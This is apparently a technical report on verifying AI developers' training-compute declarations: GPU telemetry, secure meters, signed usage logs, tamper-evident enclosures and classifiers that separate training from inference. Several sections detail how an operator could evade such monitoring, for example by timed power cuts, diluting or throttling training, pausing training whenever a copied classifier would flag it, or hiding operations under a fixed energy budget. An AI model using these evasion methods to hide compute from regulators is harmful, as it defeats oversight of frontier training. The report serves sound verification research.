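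Even an honest operator would sometimes send wrong data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list fixes for duplicate serial numbers on the GB200, which combines NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs, and for GPUs that still appeared to be working after certain serious errors. Before another fix, the agent failed to send a server's details if one of its GPUs was invisible to NVML. It now sends details for the GPUs it can detect. These are normal bugs in a young monitoring product, but in compute accounting, a duplicate serial number could make two chips look like one, and work done on an invisible chip could be left out of the total.

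### What the chip signs

Fleet Intelligence does include a signature made by the GPU, but it covers the GPU's state and not its use. Once a day, or when the operator asks, the agent requests the firmware fingerprints, or measurements, used for attestation. The GPU signs them, and the agent sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which checks them against NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

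The request can include a nonce, a random number that the verifier chooses so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. NVIDIA's attestation tool has an option for this. The evidence still passes through software on the server. Intel describes this for GPUs in confidential virtual machines, where the GPU's driver supplies the evidence and could withhold it.

NVIDIA describes device signatures only for these measurements, not for utilisation, clock speed or power, which the agent sends as ordinary telemetry. In the dashboard, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the integrity check appears under a machine's Status tab, and the graphs of utilisation, temperature and power appear under Telemetry. If chip 7,312 passed its daily check, the verifier would know that it was a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware, but would have no reliable information about how heavily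 it had been used since the day before.

Version 1.5 of the service added report signing, which produces a PDF of the operator's inventory report signed with an NVIDIA certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA issued the PDF and that nobody has edited it since. The usage data came from the hosts, so a false reading would still appear in a validly signed PDF.

Coverage also varies by chip generation. According to NVIDIA, the agent supports Ampere (which includes the A100), Ada Lovelace (L40), Hopper (H100), Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips, and only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. The 20,000 H100-class chips in the example could therefore send telemetry to Fleet Intelligence but would get no daily integrity check.

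### The requirement for cloud companies outside the United States

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the requirement was meant to combat smuggling and diversion by letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. It also said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about five times as many as in the example cluster.

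NVIDIA's new requirement extends an earlier one. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Elsewhere enrolment was voluntary. The software estimates a chip's location by combining telemetry with measurements of network delay, according to the same Tom's Hardware article. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect chips at customers' sites. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what the penalty would be, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*.

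The supported chips do not fit this purpose well. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs through regional trade routes. The AD102 belongs to the Ada Lovelace generation, so Fleet Intelligence cannot attest any of the three. Checking their identity would rely on what the host reports and on in-person inspections.

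The requirement would do little directly to help verify training-compute reports, because it concerns where chips are, and the announcement sets no duty to report how much work they do. It also leaves out American cloud companies and developers with their own data centers in the United States, where much of the training covered by California's and New York's laws is likely to happen. Still, it would put the agent, which already collects clock speed and utilisation, on many more hosts. If a regulator ever asked these neoclouds for usage data, part of the system for collecting it would already be in place, but the readings would still be unsigned.

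### Counters in confidential-computing mode

Confidential-computing mode turns the GPU into a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected setting in which O'Gara and colleagues would ideally collect the count. However, NVIDIA explained in a 2023 technical post that the H100 disables all performance counters in this mode to prevent side-channel attacks. In these attacks, an attacker infers secrets from indirect traces of a computation, such as detailed counts of instructions and memory accesses.

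NVIDIA offers a developer mode that behaves like the confidential mode but leaves the counters on and the protections off. Developers can use it to tune a program before running it on real data, but it doesn't help a regulator, because a customer with secrets to protect would not train in it.

An H100 operator therefore has to choose between firmware attestation and performance counters. In confidential mode the chip can attest its firmware, but its counters are off. Outside that mode the counters work, but Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation. Blackwell chips can have both outside confidential mode, though the counts remain unsigned. Monfared and colleagues similarly note that confidential mode protects the workload and gives telemetry basic protection, but does not guarantee any accounting of resources.

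Privacy and metering probably conflict less than the H100's design suggests. A compute report needs only one total for a long period, not the frequent, detailed readings that side-channel attacks rely on. A secure meter could keep counting inside the protected part of the chip and release only an hourly sum. The cloud provider would learn little from a single chip's hourly sum that it could not already guess from the power draw.

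### The readings side by side

| Reading | Exists today | Signed by the chip | Who can reset or alter it | Convertible to operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML's GPU utilisation | Yes | No | Host administrator | Upper limit only |
| Tensor-core activity | Yes, but off in the H100's confidential mode | No | Host administrator; a profiler can interrupt it | Roughly, with the number format |
| Operation and instruction counters | Yes, for short profiling sessions; off in the H100's confidential mode | No | Anyone allowed to run a profiler | Yes, for the events the tool selected |
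| Memory and link traffic | Yes | No | Host administrator | No |
| Energy total | Yes | No | Host administrator; restarts when the driver reloads | Loosely |
| Per-process accounting | If the administrator turns it on | No | Host administrator | No |
| Cloud billing records | For rented chips | No | Cloud provider | Upper limit only |
| Firmware measurements | Blackwell and newer in Fleet Intelligence; H100 in confidential mode | Yes | Nobody without the chip's key, undetected | No |
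| Fleet Intelligence inventory report | Yes | No, NVIDIA signs the PDF | Host administrator, before the data reaches NVIDIA | No |

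## Counting and signing so that the operator cannot alter the result

A host's administrator can change the usage readings available today, so the count in a signed usage log has to stay inside protected hardware from the arithmetic units to the signature. Most of the necessary parts already exist in other devices, but their designers rarely had to protect them from the machine's owner.

### A counter that only goes up

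A secure meter is a counter that the chip's operator cannot reset or alter. It could count the same events as today's performance counters. O'Gara and colleagues propose that it count arithmetic operations, tensor-core use and the data moving through memory and off the chip. They would allow a reset only in agreed circumstances, such as a licence renewal. A compute report doesn't need that exception, because the verifier can subtract the running total before the rental from the total after it.

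The counter also has to be large enough not to overflow. A 64-bit counter of individual operations would overflow after about five hours on an H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a related design that sets aside 12 bytes (96 bits) for each chip's count, enough for more than two million years at that rate.

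The security module that signs the count can be small and simple, which makes it easier to check for flaws. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a perfectly secure module will sign a corrupted count if it receives one. The connection between the meter and the module therefore needs as much protection as either of them.

### Keeping the count when the power goes off

A monotonic counter can only increase, and unlike an ordinary counter, it keeps its value when the chip loses power. Flash memory can store that value without power, but it is slow to write, and its cells typically wear out after a few thousand to a hundred thousand rewrites. An H100 in the example performs about 3.5×10^14 operations per second, so it cannot update a count in flash after each one.

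O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways around this. The chip could save the total at intervals, such as once an hour, and carry a capacitor that stores just enough energy to save the latest total when the power fails. Or it could leave out the capacitor and add a fixed amount to the total each time it starts, to cover whatever it might have lost.

If the count is saved only once an hour, a power cut just before a save loses an hour's operations. At the example's average rate, that is 1.25×10^18 operations per chip, or 2.5×10^22 if all 20,000 chips lose power once, which is 0.04% of the declared 6×10^25. However, an operator who deliberately cut the power before every save would keep the total from ever rising. Hiding only the 4×10^25 operations between the threshold and the declaration would take about 960 well-timed cuts per chip, or roughly ten a day, which a developer who wanted to avoid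 the law might well accept.

Rounding up the count after a power cut removes the developer's incentive to cause one. The added amount must cover the most the chip could have done since the last save. For an H100, that is an hour of 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed, or 7.1×10^18 operations. Every power cut then raises the total, so any error overstates the developer's compute.

| Method | Every chip loses power once | Every chip loses power daily | Operator cuts power before every save |
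|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly saving only | Up to 0.04% too low | Up to 4% too low | Total never rises |
| Hourly saving, rounding up at each start | Up to 0.24% too high | Up to 24% too high | Total nearly six times too high |
| Hourly saving with a working capacitor | Almost exact | Almost exact | Almost exact |

Rounding up could be unfair to an honest developer with an unreliable cluster. Llama 3's training failed about every three hours, which would mean 800 failures in 100 days. If each failure cut the power to the whole cluster, rounding up would add 1.1×10^26 operations, enough on its own to put the declared run over the threshold. If each failure cut the power to only one server with eight chips, rounding up would add less than 0.1%. Saving every minute instead of every hour would reduce the error sixtyfold, but it would require about 1.6 million writes over a three-year life instead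 of 26,000, and the chip would have to spread them over many flash cells.

A sensible design would combine the two methods. The capacitor would save the exact value in normal use, and the chip would round up if this save was missing at startup, so an operator would gain nothing by disabling the capacitor.

Someone could also try to restore an old copy of the flash memory. O'Gara and colleagues recommend memory that only one component on the chip can read or write, either through encryption or because nothing else connects to it. The log provides a second check, because the restored total would be lower than one the verifier already holds.

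### A clock and a key

The verifier needs to know whether the chip did its work during the 100-day rental or before it. A real-time clock keeps calendar time even while the chip is off, so it needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that ticks at a steady rate and corrects itself for temperature and pressure. An operator might still try to change the counter's rate by manipulating the temperature, pressure or power supply. The chip could respond to abnormal sensor readings by deleting its keys.

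Tampering with the clock distorts a count of operations less than a count of hours. If the clock ran at 60% of its proper speed, a meter that measured hours would record the example's 48 million chip-hours as 28.8 million. A meter that counted operations would assign work to the wrong dates but still count all of it.

The chip creates its own signing key so that no copy exists elsewhere. If a factory machine generated the key and copied it into the chip, the verifier would have to trust that the original was deleted. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting the matching public key in a registry with the chip's ownership record, so that a verifier can look up who owns the chip that signed a message.

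*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains why this key needs more protection than the keys many devices already contain. A chip that only checks whether its firmware is genuine needs the manufacturer's public key. That key isn't secret, so the chip only has to prevent anyone from overwriting it. A chip that signs statements about itself has to hold a private key, and anyone who obtains that key can forge the statements.

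### A complete record

The sample record below is for accelerator 7,312 in an invented rental that starts on 1 January 2027. The chip has just finished its 1,201st hour of the rental. It did 4×10^21 operations for earlier customers, logged in 3,200 hourly records.

| Field | Sample value | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Accelerator 7,312, with the manufacturer's certificate for its public key | The verifier cannot tell which chip did the work, or whether it is a real chip |
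| Account | Account 0417 | The verifier cannot connect the work to a customer |
| Unit | Operations, counting a multiply-add as two | The total could be wrong by a factor of two |
| Period | 20 February 2027, 00:00 to 01:00 UTC | The operator could move work into or out of the rental |
| Operations in the period | 1.25×10^18 | The verifier needs the previous record to work out the hour's use |
| Lifetime total | 5.50125×10^21 | A withheld record would take its operations with it |
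| Restarts so far | 14 | Repeated power cuts would go unnoticed |
| Sequence number | 4,401 | A missing record could pass for an idle hour |
| Fingerprint of the previous record | 48-byte hash of record 4,400 | Someone with a stolen key could replace a single old record |
| Verifier's challenge | Random number issued for 20 February | The operator could present an old record as the latest |
| Firmware fingerprint | 48-byte hash of the approved version | Altered firmware could have invented the count |
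| Signature | 96 bytes, covering all the fields above | Anyone could write or edit the record |

The sequence number reveals withheld records, and the fingerprint helps reveal rewritten ones. If the operator withholds record 4,400, the verifier sees the numbers jump from 4,399 to 4,401. If someone with the key writes a new version of record 4,400, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 4,401, so the forger would have to replace every later record too. The verifier would notice if it already held any of the original later records.

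The sequence number and lifetime total don't reveal missing records if the operator withholds the end of the log. Suppose it never sends the last ten days of records, which contain 10% of the declared operations. The numbering has no gap because nothing follows the missing records. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh nonce (random number) after the rental and requires each chip to produce one more record containing it. The sequence number of that record shows that 240 records are missing, and its lifetime total includes their operations.

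The lifetime totals at the start and end are enough to calculate a chip's total use. The hourly records show when the work happened and for whom. But the chip cannot detect who is renting it, so it copies the account label from the cloud provider's systems, and the signature shows only that the chip received that label.

Each record is about 300 bytes, so the 48 million records in the example would total roughly 15 GB, which would fit on a memory stick. A common format would help a verifier read records from different manufacturers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-center equipment, has a format for statements signed by devices. It separates mandatory from optional entries and fixes their order, so every device encodes the same content the same way. A usage log could use a similar structure, with an additional entry for the count.

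### Where to put the meter

A meter inside the accelerator can measure the arithmetic most directly, and its signals never leave the chip, so an attacker would find them hard to change. It also takes up little space. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would count and also stop part of the chip from working once an authorised allowance ran out. Together, the blocks would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari points out that they would have no single protective boundary, though an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

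An on-chip meter needs the manufacturer's cooperation, and a new hardware design would take years to reach data centers. Firmware might be quicker. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and one of them has full access to the rest of the chip. New firmware could, in principle, turn one of these processors into a meter. The meter would rely on the chip's existing protection against tampering, and outsiders would find proprietary firmware hard to check.

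The second option is a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that monitors the accelerator and signs claims about its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing both in a protective casing and placing the guarantee processor between the accelerator and everything else, where it could examine all the data and instructions that go in and out. Because it would be simple and separate, its designers could publish the whole design for others to inspect. This matters most to a verifier who doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer.

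A processor beside the accelerator has no direct access to the arithmetic inside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could read the accelerator's own performance counters, work out the operations from the programs the accelerator runs, or estimate them from power use. The processor could recalculate a random sample of the work to catch an accelerator that gave false results. Rechecking one of the 192 main processing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Encrypting the fast links between chips would let the processor control which chips exchange data, and would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power.

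Petrie and Aarne do not estimate what a guarantee processor would cost, but they guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support at the highest level. Some versions could use existing equipment, such as a modified network card, so they would not have to wait for a new accelerator. But an attacker could disconnect an added component more easily than one built into the chip. Ansari says nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

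The cheapest option is to run the metering software in a TEE on the host, isolated from the administrator. The meter would have access to the programs that the host sends to the accelerator and any readings the accelerator returns. An H100's counters are off in confidential mode, so the software would have to calculate the number of operations from the programs.

The main weakness of a meter on the host is that the operator can avoid it. Petrie and Aarne note that a TEE makes records harder to fake but does not stop a developer from running other software without it. If the developer in the example moved some accelerators to hosts without the meter for a week, the log would omit their work for that week. Each record would be genuine, but the total would be too low. A meter on the accelerator would keep counting no matter which host the accelerator was in.

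| Place | Security | Cost and delay | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator | Strongest if the manufacturer builds it into the hardware | Little chip area, but a new design takes years; firmware could be quicker | Every operation on that chip |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Strong if the enclosure holds; easier for outsiders to inspect | Extra hardware and cooling; some versions could use existing parts | Data and programs going in and out; operations only indirectly |
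| TEE on the host | Weakest against an operator with physical access | Mostly software | Programs that pass through that host |

The on-chip meter looks like the best long-term choice for measuring total compute. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small signing module might be enough, without a TEE. A guarantee processor can check much more, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test, but a regulator who only wants to compare a declaration with a threshold would not need that. A meter in a host's TEE could be useful sooner. Petrie and Aarne think it might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a developer would have trouble hiding a major effort to defeat it.

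### Metering that already exists

Intel has sold server processors with a built-in usage meter whose readings the hardware can sign. Under Intel's On Demand scheme, customers could activate extra features on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors by buying a one-time licence or paying according to use. Charging by use required a count that both the customer and the seller could accept.

Intel's documentation (2022) gives the layout of the record, called the meter certificate. It contains the processor's identity number, the length of one counter tick (one second by default), a master counter of how long the processor has been on, and a counter for each metered feature. The master counter only increases. Each counter takes four bytes, enough for 136 years of one-second ticks.

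The certificate begins with a four-letter code that identifies the type of data. This field is labelled "signature", but the cryptographic signature comes from a separate attestation service. On request, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the memory region that holds the certificate and can sign that fingerprint. A verifier with a copy of the certificate can recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

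The signed certificate may also be slightly out of date. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a read-only file for the certificate has been available since version 6.2. Box (2024), an Intel engineer, later added support in *tools/arch/x86/intel_sdsi* for a second file that shows the current counters. This suggests that the stored certificate can fall behind the live count, as it would if it were saved hourly.

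Unlike the sample record for chip 7,312, Intel's certificate has no calendar date, account, sequence number or link to the previous record. It also measures time rather than operations, so if an accelerator used the same design, the regulator would still have to estimate its utilisation. Still, the certificate shows that a manufacturer can put a rising counter, an identity and a signing key in a mass-produced processor.

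On Demand was less successful as a product. Customers disliked paying to unlock hardware they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether it ever became popular. Intel archived On Demand's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the feature is missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors. Accelerator customers might resent a built-in meter for similar reasons, although a regulator's meter would not charge them.

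Other projects have used TEEs to keep records of AI training. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY's approach, keys in the host processor and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at startup, and a temporary key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs could then check which software ran and on what data. The logs don't count operations directly. An auditor could calculate them, but only by seeing details of the model that developers usually keep secret. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype of their own kind of system that takes detailed power measurements. This avoids the need for those details but gives a less direct estimate of the operations.

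### When the operator can open the machine

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted signing keys from commercial TEEs. An operator with a chip's key could sign any usage count on an ordinary computer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that current TEEs are not designed to withstand an untrusted operator who has the hardware and faces no inspections. Cloud customers usually rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but in compute accounting the building's owner may be under suspicion.

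A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one gives stronger protection by reacting, for example by deleting the signing key, as Petrie and colleagues propose. Its walls might contain a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts them, and it needs a battery to keep detecting tampering when the power is off. Alternatively, the chip can calculate the key from the physical properties of the enclosure. If someone damages the enclosure, the chip can no longer recreate the key, and no battery is necessary.

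Enclosures of this kind already protect small devices that store keys for banks and other businesses. Petrie and Aarne count four on sale with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. They know of no publicly reported break of any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still expect that nation-states could defeat the best current enclosures. AI accelerators are harder to enclose than these small devices. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

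Automatically deleting keys could also cause trouble for honest operators. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, the 20,000 chips in the example would lose about 550 keys during the 100-day run, or five or six a day. Each loss would leave a gap in the log that looked the same as one caused by an attack. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, and reserve the automatic response for systems that must stop forbidden use in advance. Ansari also favours tamper evidence, and compares it with the way the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear material.

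Tamper evidence works well here because hiding a large share of the compute requires tampering with many chips. Suppose 20,000 chips performed 10^26 operations and the operator wanted the log to show 6×10^25. It could disable the meters on 8,000 chips or reduce the count by 40% on all 20,000. In the first case, an inspector who examined ten chips at random would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Even if the inspector recognised tampering only half the time, ten chips would give an 89% chance of finding it, and twenty almost 99%. Seals and the cameras that many data centers already have would make it harder for the operator to swap in untouched chips before the visit.

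Inspections would not detect a firmware flaw that let the operator alter thousands of meters over the network without leaving a mark on any of them. The manufacturer would have to release a fix, and the chips would need rollback protection, which prevents them from loading older firmware. The verifier would then stop accepting the fingerprint of the flawed version. Records already signed under that version would remain in doubt, and the regulator might have to rely on other evidence for that period, such as the provider's billing records.

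## How detailed the log must be to tell training from other work

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, consists mostly of matrix multiplications on the tensor cores, as training does. Even a tamper-proof meter would therefore record an hour of either in the same way. Most compute thresholds cover only training, and a developer with many users may use more chip-hours on inference than on training, so a regulator has to separate the two.

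Suppose the 20,000 chips in the example trained the model and also served users, and their meters show 1.1×10^26 operations in total. The developer says that 6×10^25 trained the model and 5×10^25 answered users. The regulator can check the total against the log, but not how it was divided. For training to have reached 10^26, at least four fifths of the claimed inference would have to be training. The regulator therefore only has to find out whether most of the claimed inference was something else, which is easier than classifying every hour correctly.

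### Five levels of detail

| Level of detail | What it can prove | What it discloses | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per chip | An upper limit on training | Overall use of the cluster | 8 MB |
| Hourly record | When the work happened and for which account | Start and end of runs, outages | 10 GB |
| Per-job record | Operations in each job, if the job's label is true | Number and size of experiments | 3 GB |
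| Per-second telemetry | The probable kind of work | Rhythm of the training steps | 6 TB |
| Full record of calculations | What the chips calculated, if a verifier repeats some of it | Code, data and parameters, unless the design shields them | 1.7 PB |

The first three sizes assume 200 bytes per record, though the sample record for chip 7,312 is 300 bytes. The total per chip includes two records, one from the start of the rental and one from the end. The per-job figure assumes that every chip starts a new record each time the run restarts, which happens every three hours at Llama 3's failure rate. The telemetry figure assumes nine readings of four bytes each.

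Recording every calculation is infeasible, because at the example's average rate each chip would produce about 700 TB of 16-bit results per second. A workable full record would contain the programs, their settings and short fingerprints of their inputs and outputs, so that a verifier could repeat selected pieces. The 1.7 PB figure rests on an assumed 10 KB per chip per second. The nearest published design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and captures the traffic as raw evidence for checking the calculations later. The design is only schematic.

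Storage would not be a serious obstacle at any of these levels. Even 1.7 PB would fit on about seventy large hard drives, which would cost little compared with 20,000 accelerators. It is harder to decide how much the developer has to reveal.

Per-job records are small and match how a developer would itemise a compute report, but the chip copies each job's label from the host, as it does the account label. A developer could therefore get a valid signature on a training job labelled as inference. More detailed readings are useful mainly for testing such labels.

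### How training shows up in the readings

Inference consists of reading the prompt (prefill) and generating the answer one token at a time (decode). Training consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the parameters. In a large training run, the chips also exchange results at every step, and their power draw drops during the exchange.

An hourly average hides this cycle, which takes about a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for it in the power draw of a whole data center. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings per second. At two readings per second, the log from a single meter would take 70 MB over 100 days.

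Of eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. However, all the power data was simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

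Energy use might be a simpler clue. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, because of the backward pass. The developer cannot avoid using this extra energy. But a usage log does not record how many tokens the chip processed, and an inference chip could use as much energy by processing three times as many.

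### Experiments with ordinary and disguised training

The 97% accuracy that later papers quote for identifying workloads from power readings comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, the H100's successor, and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 open models doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

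Their classifier first decided whether a recording came from AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. On models it had not seen before, it was 97% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category, training. Accuracy stayed at about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so the probe does not need to be very fast. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training because it briefly makes the chip quieter.

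Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference. The table shows the share that the classifier detected, first when it was trained only on ordinary work and then when it was also trained on the other three disguises.

| Disguise | Method | Ordinary work only | After seeing the other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked update | Split the parameter update into pieces, with inference in between | 100% | 100% |
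| Throttling | Slow the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution | Mix training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | Dilute training that changes few parameters | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Adding a check for the dip in power during the update raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. LoRA is also a poor way to hide a large initial training run, because it leaves most of the model unchanged.

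Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that chips already report through NVML, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host. They collected these once per second from nine NVIDIA GPU models, in 1,404 runs covering about 117 GPU-hours. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. It also worked on GPU models it had not learned from.

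They then attacked their own classifier in five rounds, using 20 families of methods for disguising training. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's internals. One trick placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy was likely to flag it. These tricks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. An improved classifier trained on some of them detected between 43% and 87% of the others. The detection rate was at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs, probably because of the traffic between chips.

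These results suggest that a classifier would be good at detecting disguised training but poor at measuring how much there was. If the developer in the example told the truth, misclassifying 3% of its 5×10^25 inference operations as training would add only 1.5×10^24 to the training total. If all of that work was disguised training and the classifier caught 43% of it, the estimated total would be 8.2×10^25, which is below the threshold even though the true total was 1.1×10^26. But a regulator who expected the classifier to flag 3% of the supposed inference would know that something was wrong when it flagged 43%.

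Decoy work also limits the deception, because the meter counts it. Ordinary dilution roughly halved the training speed in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If half of the 5×10^25 operations were decoys, the real training would total only about 8.5×10^25. A developer running far more inference could hide more training.

The alarm could still be wrong about an honest developer. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings included no token generation, which is a large part of serving users. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later ran their two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one that had learned from disguises labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of them as training, but completely missed a training process that shared the GPU with inference. The first classifier could flag a company as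 secretly training if it dedicates thousands of chips to reading prompts, as some serving systems do.

### Checking the work against its declaration

Kimpson tried a different approach, which suits a log with job labels. The verifier records the power pattern of each kind of work the developer declares, then looks for anything that doesn't match, so it needs no examples of training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of disguised training windows. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds.

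The reference recordings are the weak point, because the developer controls the chips while the verifier is making the recordings. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then never detected the hardest disguise, and it raised no false alarms on honest work that would have exposed the problem. When the recordings left out a declared kind of work, the monitor usually raised an alarm almost constantly. Conditions also drifted, so a monitor using references from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

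An alarm in this system flags undeclared work, which could be scientific computing as easily as training. False alarms would also be frequent. Kimpson saw one in 8.8 hours on one chip, and at that rate the 20,000 chips in the example would produce about 55,000 a day. The estimate is very rough, since the chip was idle for most of those hours, but inspectors could not investigate alarms one at a time. They would have to look for groups of chips that departed from the declaration together.

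Power readings would be much less useful for working out how many operations took place, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sits and the voltage. A developer could run its declared work efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a schedule on A100 chips that hid operations equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without raising the total energy. The same share of the example's 1.71×10^26 capacity would be 7×10^25, well over the 4×10^25 gap between the declaration and the threshold. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the most that could stay hidden fell to 5.9%, or about 10^25 in the example. A log should therefore keep its operation count, and telemetry should be used only to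 judge what the operations were for.

### An open collection of telemetry

Each experiment on real hardware used at most eight GPUs, but a frontier run uses thousands. Frontier developers are unlikely to publish labelled data from runs that large, and independent researchers have too few chips to produce it. A September 2026 proposal would fill this gap with telemetry that publicly funded computing centers voluntarily publish from their own work, labelled as training, inference or non-AI computing. Outside researchers would use it to build and attack classifiers.

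Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is the suggested starting point for collecting telemetry. It has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and a Swiss project used it to train Apertus, an open model whose parameters and training data are public. Telemetry from such a run reveals little that is secret. The collection effort could later add external power probes, network taps and signed readings from the hardware, and develop into an international body that sets measurement standards.

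The proposal has fairly plain weaknesses and lists most of them itself. The operators who volunteer would be the ones regulators worry about least, and a company could join to look cooperative while avoiding stricter checks. Participants could also forge today's readings, and people who want to hide training could use a public collection to practise. The proposal still seems worth carrying out, because without labelled data from large clusters a regulator could not know how often a classifier would wrongly flag an honest developer, even if the readings were signed.

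### Reinforcement learning does not fit the three categories

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, but its only purpose is training. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of reinforcement-learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model.

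A developer that used 5,000 chips for 20 days in this way would use 2.4 million chip-hours. At those shares, even a perfect classifier would label 2.0 to 2.2 million of them as inference. The training count would miss a smaller share of the operations than of the hours, because generating tokens depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

A verifier who looks for training by its high power draw can pick the wrong chips. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, nearly as much as chips doing initial training (620 to 649 watts). The chips updating the parameters drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent much of their time waiting for those answers.

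The detail a log needs also depends on how developers arrange reinforcement learning. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly run generation and training at the same time on separate hardware, so some chips might never perform a parameter update. *CTRL* (2026) instead places both on the same GPU, which resembles the shared-GPU case that one of the published classifiers missed. Gargiulo and Kulp, Rahman and Tajdari, and Kimpson do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs.

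The European rules seem to require a fourth category besides training, inference and other work. They count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which would probably include answers a model generates for training. Without this category, the log would undercount the total even if every label was accurate. Generation for training needs its own label and a link to the model it helped to train.

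Network traffic might help a verifier check that label. In reinforcement learning, the system sends new parameters to the generating chips after each update (*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Chips that serve the public normally need new parameters only when the developer changes the product. Frequent large transfers into supposed serving chips would therefore be suspicious, though a developer could have other reasons for them, such as switching between models. Until someone tests this method, a cautious regulator that can't tell what some generation was for could count it as training unless the developer shows that it served users.

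### Trade secrets and logs that release only totals

Under the Commission's formula, a total of 6×10^25 operations gives only the product of the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. A per-second log can help separate the two. If the log showed that the 20,000 chips completed one training step per second, each step would use about 7×10^18 operations. A competitor who learned that a step covered 2.3 million tokens could then calculate that the model had about 500 billion parameters.

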